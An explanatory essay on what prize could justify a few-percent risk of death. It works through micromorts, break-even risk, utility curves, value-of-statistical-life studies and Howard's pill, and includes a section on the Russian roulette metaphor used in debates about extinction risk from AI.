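# Russian roulette with a prize: what reward could justify a few-percent risk of death

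## What is the gamble, and why is it compared with AI?

In Russian roulette, a player loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires once at their own head. Survivors win nothing, or at most a bet, so most people can easily see that playing is a bad idea. That is no longer obvious if the prize for surviving is large enough.

In the version with a prize, a person may accept or decline a gamble. If she accepts, she dies immediately with probability p, and otherwise receives something very good, such as great wealth, a cure for an illness, or a life without ageing. If she declines, her life carries on as it would have anyway. She knows p, the draw happens once, and nobody can accept on her behalf. The most disputed cases put p at a few percent, which is well below the risk of death in the real game and far above any risk that most people run on an ordinary day.

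### How big is a few percent?

One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 16.7 percent chance of death, and one in a twenty-chamber revolver gives a 5 percent chance. Decision analysts compare such risks with ordinary ones using the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The everyday figures in this table are rough, since they vary with country, age and health.

| Risk | Micromorts | As a revolver with one bullet |
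|---|---|---|
| Driving 100 miles in the United States | about 1 | a million chambers |
| A general anaesthetic, for a healthy patient | about 10 | 100,000 chambers |
| Climbing on Everest above base camp | about 10,000 | 100 chambers |
| A 2 percent gamble | 20,000 | 50 chambers |
| A 5 percent gamble | 50,000 | 20 chambers |
| A 10 percent gamble | 100,000 | 10 chambers |
| Russian roulette | 166,667 | 6 chambers |

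The 5 percent gamble carries about the same risk of death as five Everest expeditions, or some 5,000 anaesthetics, all at once. People take the small risks near the top of the table for ordinary rewards, and economists use the extra pay that workers demand for such risks to calculate a "value of a statistical life". It is far from clear that anything measured at those levels still holds at 50,000 micromorts.

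It also matters that the gamble is taken only once. Someone who took a 5 percent risk of death every year would more likely than not be dead after fourteen years. In Russian roulette, where each turn carries a one-in-six risk, the same is true after four turns.

### Expected value, utility and break-even risk

Suppose someone offers a woman with $100,000 a coin toss that doubles her money on heads and halves it on tails. The expected value of the toss is the average of the outcomes, weighted by probability. Here it is half of $200,000 plus half of $50,000, or $125,000. That is more than the $100,000 she has now, so if she cared only about expected value, she would toss the coin.

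Many sensible people would hesitate, because the second $100,000 does less for them than the first. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to a particular person, and she compares gambles by their average utility instead of their average dollars. Risk aversion, usually written gamma, describes how fast the value of extra wealth falls as she gets richer. With a gamma of 1, every doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of utility. Doubling her wealth would then add as much utility as halving it would remove, so she is indifferent to the coin toss. With a gamma of 2, each doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before. Halving her wealth would then remove twice as much utility as doubling it would add, so she should decline the toss.

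Death has no dollar figure, but it can have a place on the same scale. Put death at 0 and her life as it stands at 100. Suppose she judges that life with the prize would be worth 110. At a 5 percent risk, the gamble is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, which is more than 100, so she should accept. At 10 percent it is worth 99, and she should decline. Somewhere in between lies her break-even risk, the highest probability of death at which taking the gamble is still as good as declining it:

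break-even risk = 1 − (utility of life now ÷ utility of life with the prize)

For her that comes to 1 − 100/110, or about 9.1 percent.

The same formula also gives the prize needed to justify a given risk. For a 5 percent risk, life with the prize has to be worth at least 105.3 on a scale where life now is 100. For a 10 percent risk the figure is 111.1, and for one pull of the trigger in real Russian roulette it is 120. The 100 stands for everything she would lose, including all the years she has left and whatever she would have done with them, so improving on it by even a twentieth takes a larger prize than it may seem. If she is already comfortable and her gamma is high, it is unclear whether any amount of money would be enough.

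The figure of 110 was made up, and the theory has no independent way of supplying it. The standard way to measure how much better a person thinks life with the prize would be is to ask what risk she would take to get it, which is the question in dispute. The formula can still show when choices are inconsistent. Someone who would take a 9 percent risk for one prize but refuses a 3 percent risk for a better one has made a mistake somewhere. Going further requires evidence about what people do when risks and rewards are real, or an argument about how good the prize would be.

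### How roulette entered the argument about AI

Some AI researchers believe that systems much more capable than humans could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for most diseases, but could also kill everyone. On this view, building them looks a lot like playing Russian roulette for a prize, and critics of the AI industry have repeatedly made the comparison.

An early and extreme example is *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an essay in the magazine Nautilus by Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They argue that to control a superintelligent system, people would have to be able to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. Explanation fails because current systems are black boxes even to their makers, and prediction fails because people would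 have to be as smart as the system to predict its exact moves. That leaves nothing to verify. They conclude that the control problem has no solution for an AI able to improve itself, and that even a "safer" AI would mean playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber".

If "almost every chamber" means five out of six, then by the formula above, life with the prize would have to be six times as good as life now. Hardly anyone who believed those odds would defend the gamble, so the essay's case depends on the odds, which it doesn't establish. If nobody can verify that a superintelligent system will behave, nobody can certify that the risk is small, but it doesn't follow that the risk is large. Hunt and Yampolskiy allow that such a system might simply neglect us, and they don't estimate how likely that is. Their premises do support their other demand, that companies should have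 to show their products are safe before deploying them.

The comparison reached a much wider audience in February 2026 through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a standard textbook on AI. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that governments were allowing private companies "to essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported the remark in Fortune the next day. Russell named no probability, and his complaint is about who controls the risk. He believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop but can't do so alone, because a competitor would overtake them and their investors would throw them out. A company in that position can't simply decline, as the gamble assumes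 a player can. Governments acting together might be able to, and for that reason Russell put the burden on world leaders in the AFP interview, which NDTV carried as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has also called the present course Russian roulette with humanity, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

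The optimists mostly dispute p. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), they point out that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K bug, failed because people noticed the problems and fixed them. They add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which gives humans a chance to step in. If they are right about that, the risk is very low, though it would still be fair to ask how low it must be to justify the gamble.

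The metaphor misleads in at least two ways. Real Russian roulette has no real prize, while the prize is the main argument for AI development. And a person who declines to play roulette is as safe as she was before, whereas everyone now alive is going to die of something. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore thinks that risky surgery on a patient with a fatal condition is a better comparison. But the AI case is worse than roulette in one respect, because a roulette player endangers only himself, while AI developers also endanger other people.

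### Where the figure of a few percent comes from

People usually say "a few percent" because the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That figure is now out of date, since the median in the next edition of the survey, published in September 2026, is 10 percent.

Both editions come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run the survey since 2016. For the older one, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked about the risk in several wordings. The famous number comes from asking how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*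 (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 researchers answered this wording, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

The mean is much higher than the median, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who has no idea which researcher is right, and so gives each of them equal credence, ends up with the mean as her own probability, which is nearly one chamber in six. The popular "few percent" comes from the median, which is also a defensible summary of the same answers.

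Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the new edition. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more. The survey went to 19,874 researchers, and about one in ten replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. The answers also date from December 2024, so they don't reflect later events.

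The question behind these figures combines extinction with a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, which everyone could survive, so none of the figures is a probability of death. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about mass death more directly in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel of AI experts. The question was how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The median expert's answer was 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Extinction would be much worse, so the experts' odds for it should be lower still.

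Prominent individuals tend to give higher estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent over the same period. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. He said so in a series of interviews whose makers admit that their sample isn't representative. Estimates also depend a lot on who is asked. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the median audience member chose the 40 to 60 percent band before the discussion started.

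A player of Russian roulette can work out the risk by counting the chambers, but researchers can only estimate the risk from AI, and their estimates differ enough to change how large the prize must be. At a 5 percent risk, the prize has to make life at least 5.3 percent better. At 18.3 percent, the mean estimate in the new survey, it has to make life about 22 percent better. These figures treat disempowerment as being as bad as death, which some people would dispute. The researchers surveyed also disagreed about which pace of AI development would leave them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 percent choosing a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one, and 29 percent the present one.

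Even if everybody agreed on p, whether one person may rationally accept the gamble and whether humanity may accept it would be separate questions, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other. The first depends on the person's own utilities, which vary with her age, her wealth, how much the prize would mean to her, and how much she fears losing what she has. The second can't be settled that way, because humanity has no single set of preferences. A sick old man and a healthy girl of ten may have very different break-even risks, and if one draw decides for both of them, at least one may be playing at odds they would have refused.

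## What are people paid to accept small risks of death?

One way to find a person's break-even risk is to look at the risks they already take for money. Roofers, loggers and truck drivers are more likely to die at work than office clerks, and they accept those jobs at the wages offered. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people accept or pay for a small change in their risk of death, divided by the size of that change to give an amount per expected death.

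### Reading a price from wages

Suppose two warehouses in the same town offer the same work, the same hours and the same chance of promotion. One of them has old forklifts, which give each worker an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in any year. To fill its jobs, it has to pay $1,000 a year more than the other. The VSL is the extra pay divided by the extra risk:

VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

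If 10,000 people work under these conditions, together they receive $10 million a year in extra pay, and on average one of them dies each year. Each has agreed to run 100 micromorts a year for $1,000, or $10 per micromort, but none has agreed to die for $10 million. A worker who would have turned down $999 has a break-even risk of 1 in 10,000 for a prize of $1,000.

Real jobs never differ in risk alone. Roofers die at work about a hundred times as often as registered nurses, and nurses earn more, so a naive comparison would suggest that workers pay for the privilege of danger. Nurses also have more schooling. To separate the two effects, economists collect data on thousands of workers and fit a wage equation:

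log(wage) = a + b × risk + c × (schooling, experience, industry, region and so on)

The number b is the proportional difference in pay associated with one more death per 100,000 workers a year, among workers who are alike in everything else the equation includes. If b is 0.002, each extra death per 100,000 is associated with 0.2 percent more pay, or $100 on a salary of $50,000. Dividing $100 by the 1 in 100,000 risk again gives a VSL of $10 million.

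Extra pay for a risk of death is hard to measure because it amounts to a fraction of a percent, while pay varies severalfold between workers for reasons unrelated to danger. Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, noisy and far from town. If economists leave out these features, they will mistake the pay for them for pay for the risk of death. Better studies therefore account for these features and for the rate of non-fatal injuries, since workers may want compensation for the risk of injury too.

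Economists also commonly use surveys to ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk, or look at what people pay for safer products. All the methods concern small risks. A 2024 memo to government economists, posted by the U.S. Coast Guard, describes a VSL of $13.2 million as "what people are willing to pay to reduce low-level mortality risks", or what they demand to face such risks, for example $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

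### The official value and the range in the research

American agencies use the VSL to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page that took effect in March 2026, gives a current figure of $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, or $14.20 per micromort. The department used $9.1 million for 2012.

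The increase comes from yearly adjustments for prices and incomes, not from new evidence about what workers want. In 2013 the department reviewed the available studies, settled on $9.1 million, and decided in its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* that the value should rise in step with real incomes. The $14.2 million therefore rests on studies from before 2013 and on the assumption that people who become 10 percent richer want 10 percent more for the same risk.

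More recent research gives lower values. Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025), in *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life*, pooled 113 American estimates from 19 studies published between 1999 and 2019. Ten studies looked at what people actually did, mostly in the labour market, and nine were surveys. The researchers combined the estimates in 49 ways, and 38 of the results fell between $6 million and $10 million. They suggest a central value of about $8 million, though they call their dataset preliminary and their results a demonstration of the method.

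The largest analysis so far is *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers more than 4,000 estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) from 277 studies in 49 countries. For its main values, the OECD used the roughly 2,400 estimates published since 2009. *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, a chapter of the report, gives an average of $7.2 million for the American part, which has 1,042 estimates from 38 studies. The 95 percent confidence interval is $5.4 million to $8.9 million. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* scales this average to the average American income and arrives at $8.5 million.

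These figures are in the dollars of different years, so the last column of the table gives the Department of Transportation's value for each figure's year.

| Source | VSL for the United States | Dollars of | Department's value for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newbold and colleagues | about $8 million (range $6–10 million) | 2020 | $11.6 million |
| OECD | $8.5 million | 2022 | $12.5 million |

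In both comparisons, the official value is nearly 50% higher than the research value. Either figure could be right, but treating the $14.2 million as what workers have been shown to demand overstates the evidence.

Income affects the VSL more than any other factor the OECD examined. The OECD's average VSL for low- and middle-income countries is about $1 million, roughly an eighth of the American figure. A VSL compares how much someone values a little more safety with how much she values a little more money, and a poor family has urgent uses for the money. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that people in poor countries care only an eighth as much about staying alive. For the same reason, a rich person would probably want much more money than a poor one to take the same gamble.

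The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in January 2026 because it considered the estimates too uncertain, according to ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). The agency will still count the reduction in emissions, and Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) adds that the Clean Air Act never required it to weigh costs against monetized benefits. But avoided deaths made up over 98 percent of the monetized benefits in the agency's analysis of its recent air quality standards, as Newbold and colleagues point out. Although the estimates are uncertain, leaving the deaths out of the dollar total has the same effect as valuing them at zero, which is a worse guess than any figure in the table.

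### Why the wage figures may be wrong

Publication bias may be the most serious problem. Imagine twenty economists who each estimate b from a small, noisy sample. Some get very large values, some get values near zero, and a few find that danger lowers pay. Because that last result looks like a mistake, the economists who get it try another version of the equation or don't publish. The average published estimate is then too high. The usual sign of this bias is that the least precise studies report the largest values.

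Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, corrected wage studies for this bias and cut the average VSL by 70 to 80 percent. That would reduce a VSL of $10 million to $2 million or $3 million. Other researchers get much smaller corrections. Newbold and colleagues' estimates fall from about $8 million to about $6 million under one standard method. They also report that the economist Kip Viscusi found little bias in American studies that use the government's census of workplace deaths. His corrected central value is $8.8 million.

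Part of the disagreement is about the correction's assumption that any link between a study's imprecision and the size of its estimate is a sign of bias. If some groups of workers really demand more pay for risk, and their demands are also harder to measure, the correction will remove a real difference. The OECD left its own values uncorrected, partly for reasons like this, though it granted that the bias could be large. On this evidence, the best guess for Americans seems to be between $6 million and $10 million, but $2 million or $3 million can't be ruled out.

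Economists also seldom know the risk an individual worker faces, so they use the average for his occupation or industry. A man who tars flat garage roofs is assigned the same risk as one who repairs steeples. These averages can rest on very few deaths. In 2024, 24 people died in fishing and hunting jobs in the United States, and a few more or fewer would have changed the rate noticeably.

Random errors of this kind blur the link between risk and pay, which makes the VSL look too small. Better data should therefore raise the VSL, but the evidence is mixed. The OECD grouped wage and consumer studies from all countries by their source of risk data. Studies that used the American census of fatal injuries had an average VSL of $5.3 million, while the others averaged $9.9 million. The OECD warns that the two groups may differ in other ways too, so its comparison doesn't explain the gap. An earlier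 collection of 550 wage estimates based on the census, cited by Newbold and colleagues, gave $10.6 million to $12.2 million.

Workers may not know the risks either, and wages can only reflect the risks they believe they are taking. Suppose a warehouse worker thinks that the old forklifts add a 1 in 20,000 risk of death each year and accepts it for $500 a year. Based on her own estimate of the risk, the VSL is $10 million. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, an economist who divides $500 by the true risk will get $5 million. When workers overestimate the risk, the economist's figure will be too high instead.

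Self-selection is a separate problem that would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and 100 jobs with an extra risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year. The 100 least fearful workers would each take one for an extra $300 a year or less, while the other 900 would want at least $2,000. Employers need only 100 people, so the extra pay settles at around $300. The measured VSL is then $3 million, though for nine out of ten workers it is at least $20 million. Wages reflect what the least reluctant workers will accept for a risk, and the typical person would probably want more.

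An employer can hire only the people who mind the risk least, but a draw that decides for the whole town also includes the other 900 people.

### A career in a dangerous job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) counted 5,070 deaths from injuries at work, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, which is 33 micromorts a year. The rates vary widely by occupation, as the bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations* shows.

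The risk of dying on the job over a forty-year career is one minus the chance of surviving every year, or 1 − (1 − r)^40 for a yearly death rate r. At 100 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, this is 3.9 percent.

| Occupation | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, 2024 | Deaths, 2024 | Risk over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 110.4 | 51 | 4.3% |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 88.8 | 24 | 3.5% |
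| Roofers | 48.7 | 104 | 1.9% |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 37.8 | 14 | 1.5% |
| Refuse collectors | 37.4 | 36 | 1.5% |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 36.7 | 73 | 1.5% |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 25.7 | 950 | 1.0% |
| Construction labourers | 15.8 | 334 | 0.6% |
| Firefighters | 4.0 | 26 | 0.2% |
| All workers | 3.3 | 5,070 | 0.1% |
| Registered nurses | 0.4 | 13 | 0.02% |

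Loggers run a risk of death of a few percent if they stay in the job for forty years and it gets no safer. The figures for smaller occupations are rough, since one bad year can move them. The figures also leave out diseases people get at work, so they understate the danger of some jobs.

Multiplying a logger's extra risk of death by the VSL gives an estimate of how much extra he should earn for taking it. His annual risk is about 107 per 100,000 higher than the average worker's, which is worth about $15,200 a year at the Department of Transportation's value and $8,600 at $8 million. At $2.5 million, roughly what remains of a $10 million estimate after the harshest correction for publication bias, it is worth about $2,700. A logger's pay also reflects the hard labour, remote sites and modest schooling requirements of the job, so his pay alone can't be used to check these figures.

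Loggers' wages don't directly show what a 4 percent gamble is worth, because a logging career differs from the gamble in ways that nearly all make the risk easier to accept. The simplest difference is timing. Take someone aged twenty who would otherwise live to eighty. A 4.3 percent chance of dying today shortens her life by 2.6 years on average. If the same risk is spread evenly over the next forty years, the average death comes at forty, and the expected loss is about 1.7 years. A logger who dies at forty has also earned twenty years of wages, whereas someone who loses the gamble gets no prize.

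A logger can also quit. He decides each year whether to take another risk of about 0.1 percent, rather than accepting a 4 percent risk all at once, and he can reconsider if he has children, hurts his back or sees a colleague die. If he logs for five years and then drives a school bus, his risk of dying from logging is about half a percent. The 4 percent figure applies only to those who log for forty years.

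A logger also has some control over his risk. He can refuse to fell a leaning tree in a high wind, for example. Many workers probably believe they are more careful than average, and although some of them must be wrong, the belief still affects the pay they ask for. In Russian roulette, being careful does not reduce the risk of pulling the trigger. Safety law also limits the danger at work, even for workers who would accept more.

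For these reasons, a logger's consent to a 4 percent risk of death spread over his working life is poor evidence that he would accept the same risk this afternoon, even for the same total pay. The value of a statistical life (VSL) can't simply be scaled up to a risk this large, because it measures the price of small changes in risk.

### People who accept one percent at once

Space Shuttle crews are the clearest case of people taking a risk of that size in a matter of days. The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and all seven people on board died on two of them, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That is one flight in 68, or 1.5 percent, which is more than a logger's risk over thirteen years. With only two losses, the true average risk could have been anywhere from well under 1 percent to 5 percent.

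It's less clear that the early crews knew how much risk they were accepting. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the high figures and the managers the low ones. At 1 in 100,000, a launch would have been about as dangerous as a general anaesthetic.

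Later crews can't have believed that. Columbia was the second shuttle lost in 113 missions, a loss rate of 1.8 percent. NASA flew 22 more missions and had no trouble finding astronauts for them. The astronauts may have thought the repairs had made the shuttle safer, but they could hardly have thought it was safe.

Everest is the other familiar example. *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921–2006* (Paul Firth and colleagues, 2008) put the death rate at 1.3 percent among the roughly 14,000 people who went above base camp in that period. Climbers sometimes divide deaths by the number who reach the summit instead, which gives a much higher figure because many people turn back. A large share of the 14,000 were Sherpas and other hired workers who carried loads and fixed ropes for wages, in a country where few other jobs pay as well. Their choice looks more like the logger's than their clients'.

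By the formula from the first section, an astronaut who knew that the risk was 1.5 percent and flew anyway must have valued life with the flight at 101.5 or more, on a scale where life without it is 100. For a climber who accepts a 1.3 percent risk, the figure is 101.3. A 5 percent risk requires 105.3, which is more than three times as large an improvement. The astronaut's choice doesn't show whether she would have accepted that risk.

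It would be odd to call all these people irrational. Many had trained for years, understood the dangers better than almost anyone, and had families they wanted to come home to. They are good evidence that sane people will sometimes take a 1 percent risk of death for something other than survival. But they are very unusual. NASA chose its astronauts from thousands of applicants, and most people never apply. Most people who could afford to climb Everest don't try. Climbers can also reduce their risk by turning around in bad weather, though astronauts have little control once the engines are lit.

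Money doesn't explain much of this risk-taking. Astronauts earn a government salary, and many of them could have earned more as airline pilots or engineers. Everest's paying clients spend tens of thousands of dollars to attempt the climb. If people would have paid to run the risk, dividing their pay by the danger gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) that is meaningless or even negative. They wanted to go to space or stand on the summit, and they couldn't do either without the danger.

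## Can any sum of money make up for a few-percent chance of death?

The simplest way to price a 5 percent risk of death is to take 5 percent of the value of a statistical life (VSL). With a VSL of $10 million, that gives $500,000, which is too low.

The warehouse worker with the old forklifts will almost certainly live to spend her extra $1,000, and it hardly changes how much she would value another dollar. At a 5 percent risk, she has a one in twenty chance of dying, and the payment can make up for that only in the nineteen cases in which she lives. A payment large enough to do so would make her noticeably richer, and the richer she gets, the less she values each further dollar. The payment she needs therefore rises faster than the risk.

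### The payment that balances the risk

Give death a utility of 0, as before, and write p for the risk, u(before) for the utility of her life as it stands and u(after) for its utility with the money. She breaks even when

(1 − p) × u(after) = u(before)

This is the break-even formula from the first section, rearranged to show what the money has to achieve. To get an answer in dollars, she needs a curve that links utility to consumption (what she spends in a year). *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a paper on whether faster growth could justify a risk of extinction, starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a forty-year-old American with perhaps forty years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

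Write c for her consumption, with c = 1 for what she spends now, and choose the units so that a small increase in c adds the same amount to utility. A year of her present life then has a utility of 6. A gamma of 2 gives the curve its shape, −1/c, and adding 7 brings it to the right height:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

At c = 1 this is 6, as expected. The number of years she has left cancels because it multiplies both sides of the break-even condition.

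For a 5 percent risk, u(after) has to be 6 ÷ 0.95, or 6.316. That leaves 0.684 for 1/c, so c is 1.46. She needs 46 percent more consumption every year for life, or about $58,500 a year instead of $40,000. The naive calculation gives her 5 percent of six years' consumption for each year of life, which raises her consumption by only 30 percent. Less than 2 of the 16 percentage points between these answers come from the fact that she can't spend the money if she dies. Nearly all the rest is because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. Over forty years, ignoring interest, the naive sum comes to $480,000 and the correct one to about $740,000.

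The table gives the extra consumption she would need every year for life. Gamma 1 is logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c, and gamma 3 is 6.5 − 1/(2c²). Under all three curves, a year of her present life is worth six years' consumption.

| Risk of death | Naive sum | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| 2% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| 5% | 30% | 37% | 46% | 65% |
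| 10% | 60% | 95% | 200% | no sum is enough |
| 16.7% (one bullet in six) | 100% | 232% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The choice of curve hardly matters at a 1 percent risk of death, but at 10 percent it determines whether she should accept a prize that doubles her spending, hold out for one that triples it, or refuse any prize.

### Why there may be a ceiling

With a gamma of 2, her utility can never pass 7, because 1/c shrinks towards zero as she gets richer but never goes below it. Suppose someone offers her as much money as she could ever spend. Her utility rises from 6 to almost 7, so she should refuse any risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14.3 percent. If U is the upper limit of utility on any such curve, then whatever the payment,

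break-even risk ≤ 1 − u(before) ÷ U

On the scale from the first section, where her present life counts as 100, unlimited money would raise it to 116.7. A prize would have to raise it to 120 to justify one pull of the trigger in real Russian roulette, so she should refuse to play however large the prize. With a gamma of 3, unlimited money would raise it to 108.3, and the highest risk of death she should accept for any sum is 7.7 percent.

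Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so for a large enough fortune she would accept almost certain death. She would play with one bullet in six for about 3.3 times her present consumption, or $133,000 a year, and accept a 50 percent chance of death for about 400 times, or $16 million a year. Jones finds a similar result unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with a gamma above 1.

With a gamma above 1, the ceiling on acceptable risk also falls as people get richer, because they have less to gain from even a huge prize. If everyone has the gamma 2 curve, someone who already spends $400,000 a year has a utility of 6.9 and should never accept more than a 1.4 percent risk of death for money. For someone who spends $20,000 a year, the ceiling is 28.6 percent.

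### How sure is the ceiling?

The ceiling depends on two numbers, gamma and the value of a year of life in years' consumption, which Jones puts at 6. Writing v for the second,

ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 + (gamma − 1) × v)

Wage studies give only rough estimates of v, and they measure it among the people who mind danger least, so the typical VSL might be nearer $20 million than $10 million. If so, v is 12, the ceiling for gamma 2 drops to 7.7 percent, and making up for a 5 percent risk takes 171 percent more consumption instead of 46 percent. If instead the harshest correction for publication bias is right, the VSL is about $2.5 million and the ceiling rises to 39 percent.

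Gamma is harder to estimate, because a study of small risks provides almost no information about how fast the value of extra money falls as somebody becomes rich. Other evidence is mixed. On the gamma 2 curve, a year lived on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700, has negative utility, meaning it is worse than death. On the gamma 3 curve, the threshold is about $11,100. Many people live on less than either amount and plainly want to go on living, so neither curve can hold for everyone at every income. Either could still be right for Americans who get richer.

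The U.S. Department of Transportation's rule that the VSL rises in step with income also fits badly with a ceiling on the risk that money can justify. People who become 10 percent richer want about 12 percent more for the same risk on the logarithmic curve, about 23 percent more with gamma 2, and about 35 percent more with gamma 3. A curve on which the VSL rises in step with income has no such ceiling, and on that curve the price of playing with one bullet in six is about three times current consumption. The rule is an assumption, so this is weak evidence. But anyone who uses it and also holds that no fortune could justify a 15 percent risk should explain how both can be true.

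In *Your Money or Your Life* (2005), by contrast, the decision analysts James Smith and Ralph Keeney give an example in which no sum could make up for a 5 percent chance of death. They imagine Jack, a thirty-year-old professor who earns $60,000 a year and will stay in perfect health until he dies. He expects to live another 44.15 years, and his utility would be 44.15 if he could spend without limit. They calculate that his limited wealth lowers it by 1.97, so no payment could justify a risk above 1.97 ÷ 44.15, or about 4.5 percent.

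Jack isn't unusually attached to life. If he spends $40,000 a year, a year of his life is worth a little under five years' consumption to him, which is less than Jones assumes. But money stops mattering to him much sooner, because Smith and Keeney give him a utility curve with a gamma of 4 at that level of spending, and it keeps rising as he spends more. In their example, he is roughly indifferent between $40,000 a year and a coin toss for either $50,000 or $35,000 a year. Anyone who would eagerly take that toss has a lower gamma than Jack, and probably a higher ceiling on the risk of death they would accept for money.

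Jack is a made-up professor, so his example can't settle what anyone's gamma is, but it does show that an ordinary dislike of gambling with one's income is enough to rule out a 5 percent risk of death for any sum of money. For an average American, I would be too confident if I gave only the table's 46 percent. Some sum probably exists, most likely between a third more than present spending and three times present spending, but there is a real chance that none does.

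### Howard's pill

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, reached the idea of a ceiling by asking about a pill. In his 1980 paper *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), a person is offered x dollars to swallow a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p. Howard's first example is a 1 in 10,000 risk for $1,000, the same trade-off as in the warehouse with the old forklifts.

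Howard first asks the person what steady yearly consumption, above bare survival, he would accept in place of his uncertain prospects. He then asks how much of that consumption the person would trade for a longer life, which lets him express any combination of spending and lifespan as a single number, w. Dying on the spot makes w zero. The payment x buys an annuity, a fixed income for as long as the person lives, and so raises his consumption every year. Finally, Howard measures the person's attitude to risk and gives him the utility function

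u(w) = −e^(−w/r)

where r is larger for people who tolerate more risk. Instant death has a utility of −1. More money brings utility closer to 0, but it never gets there. If the person's life as it stands has a utility of −0.1, then unlimited money can gain him at most 0.1, while death costs him 0.9. He breaks even at a risk of 10 percent, and beyond that no value of x is large enough. Howard gives this limit its own symbol, as the maximum acceptable probability of death.

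For small risks, the same person would accept an ordinary sum of money. Howard argues that a money "value of life" makes sense only for such risks, where the payment x rises almost exactly in proportion to the probability of death p. *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) extends the method to severe disability, so that a person can use the same scale to weigh a pill that might cripple him and one that might kill him.

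Howard assumes that the money a person leaves behind is worth nothing to them, and the table above does the same. This assumption matters a lot because some parents would accept certain death in exchange for enough money for their children. If the family were paid either way, there would be no limit to the risk these parents would take. But this gamble pays only survivors, so a parent who died would leave the children none of the prize.

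### Paying to take a bullet out

People also pay to get rid of risks, and these sums are smaller. Suppose the woman with the gamma 2 curve already faces a 5 percent risk of death and can pay to remove it. She should be willing to pay until her utility falls to 95 percent of 6, or 5.7, which means giving up 23 percent of her consumption for life. She wanted 46 percent more consumption to take on the same risk. She can't pay more than she has, even to escape certain death, but there is no limit on what she may ask for accepting a risk.

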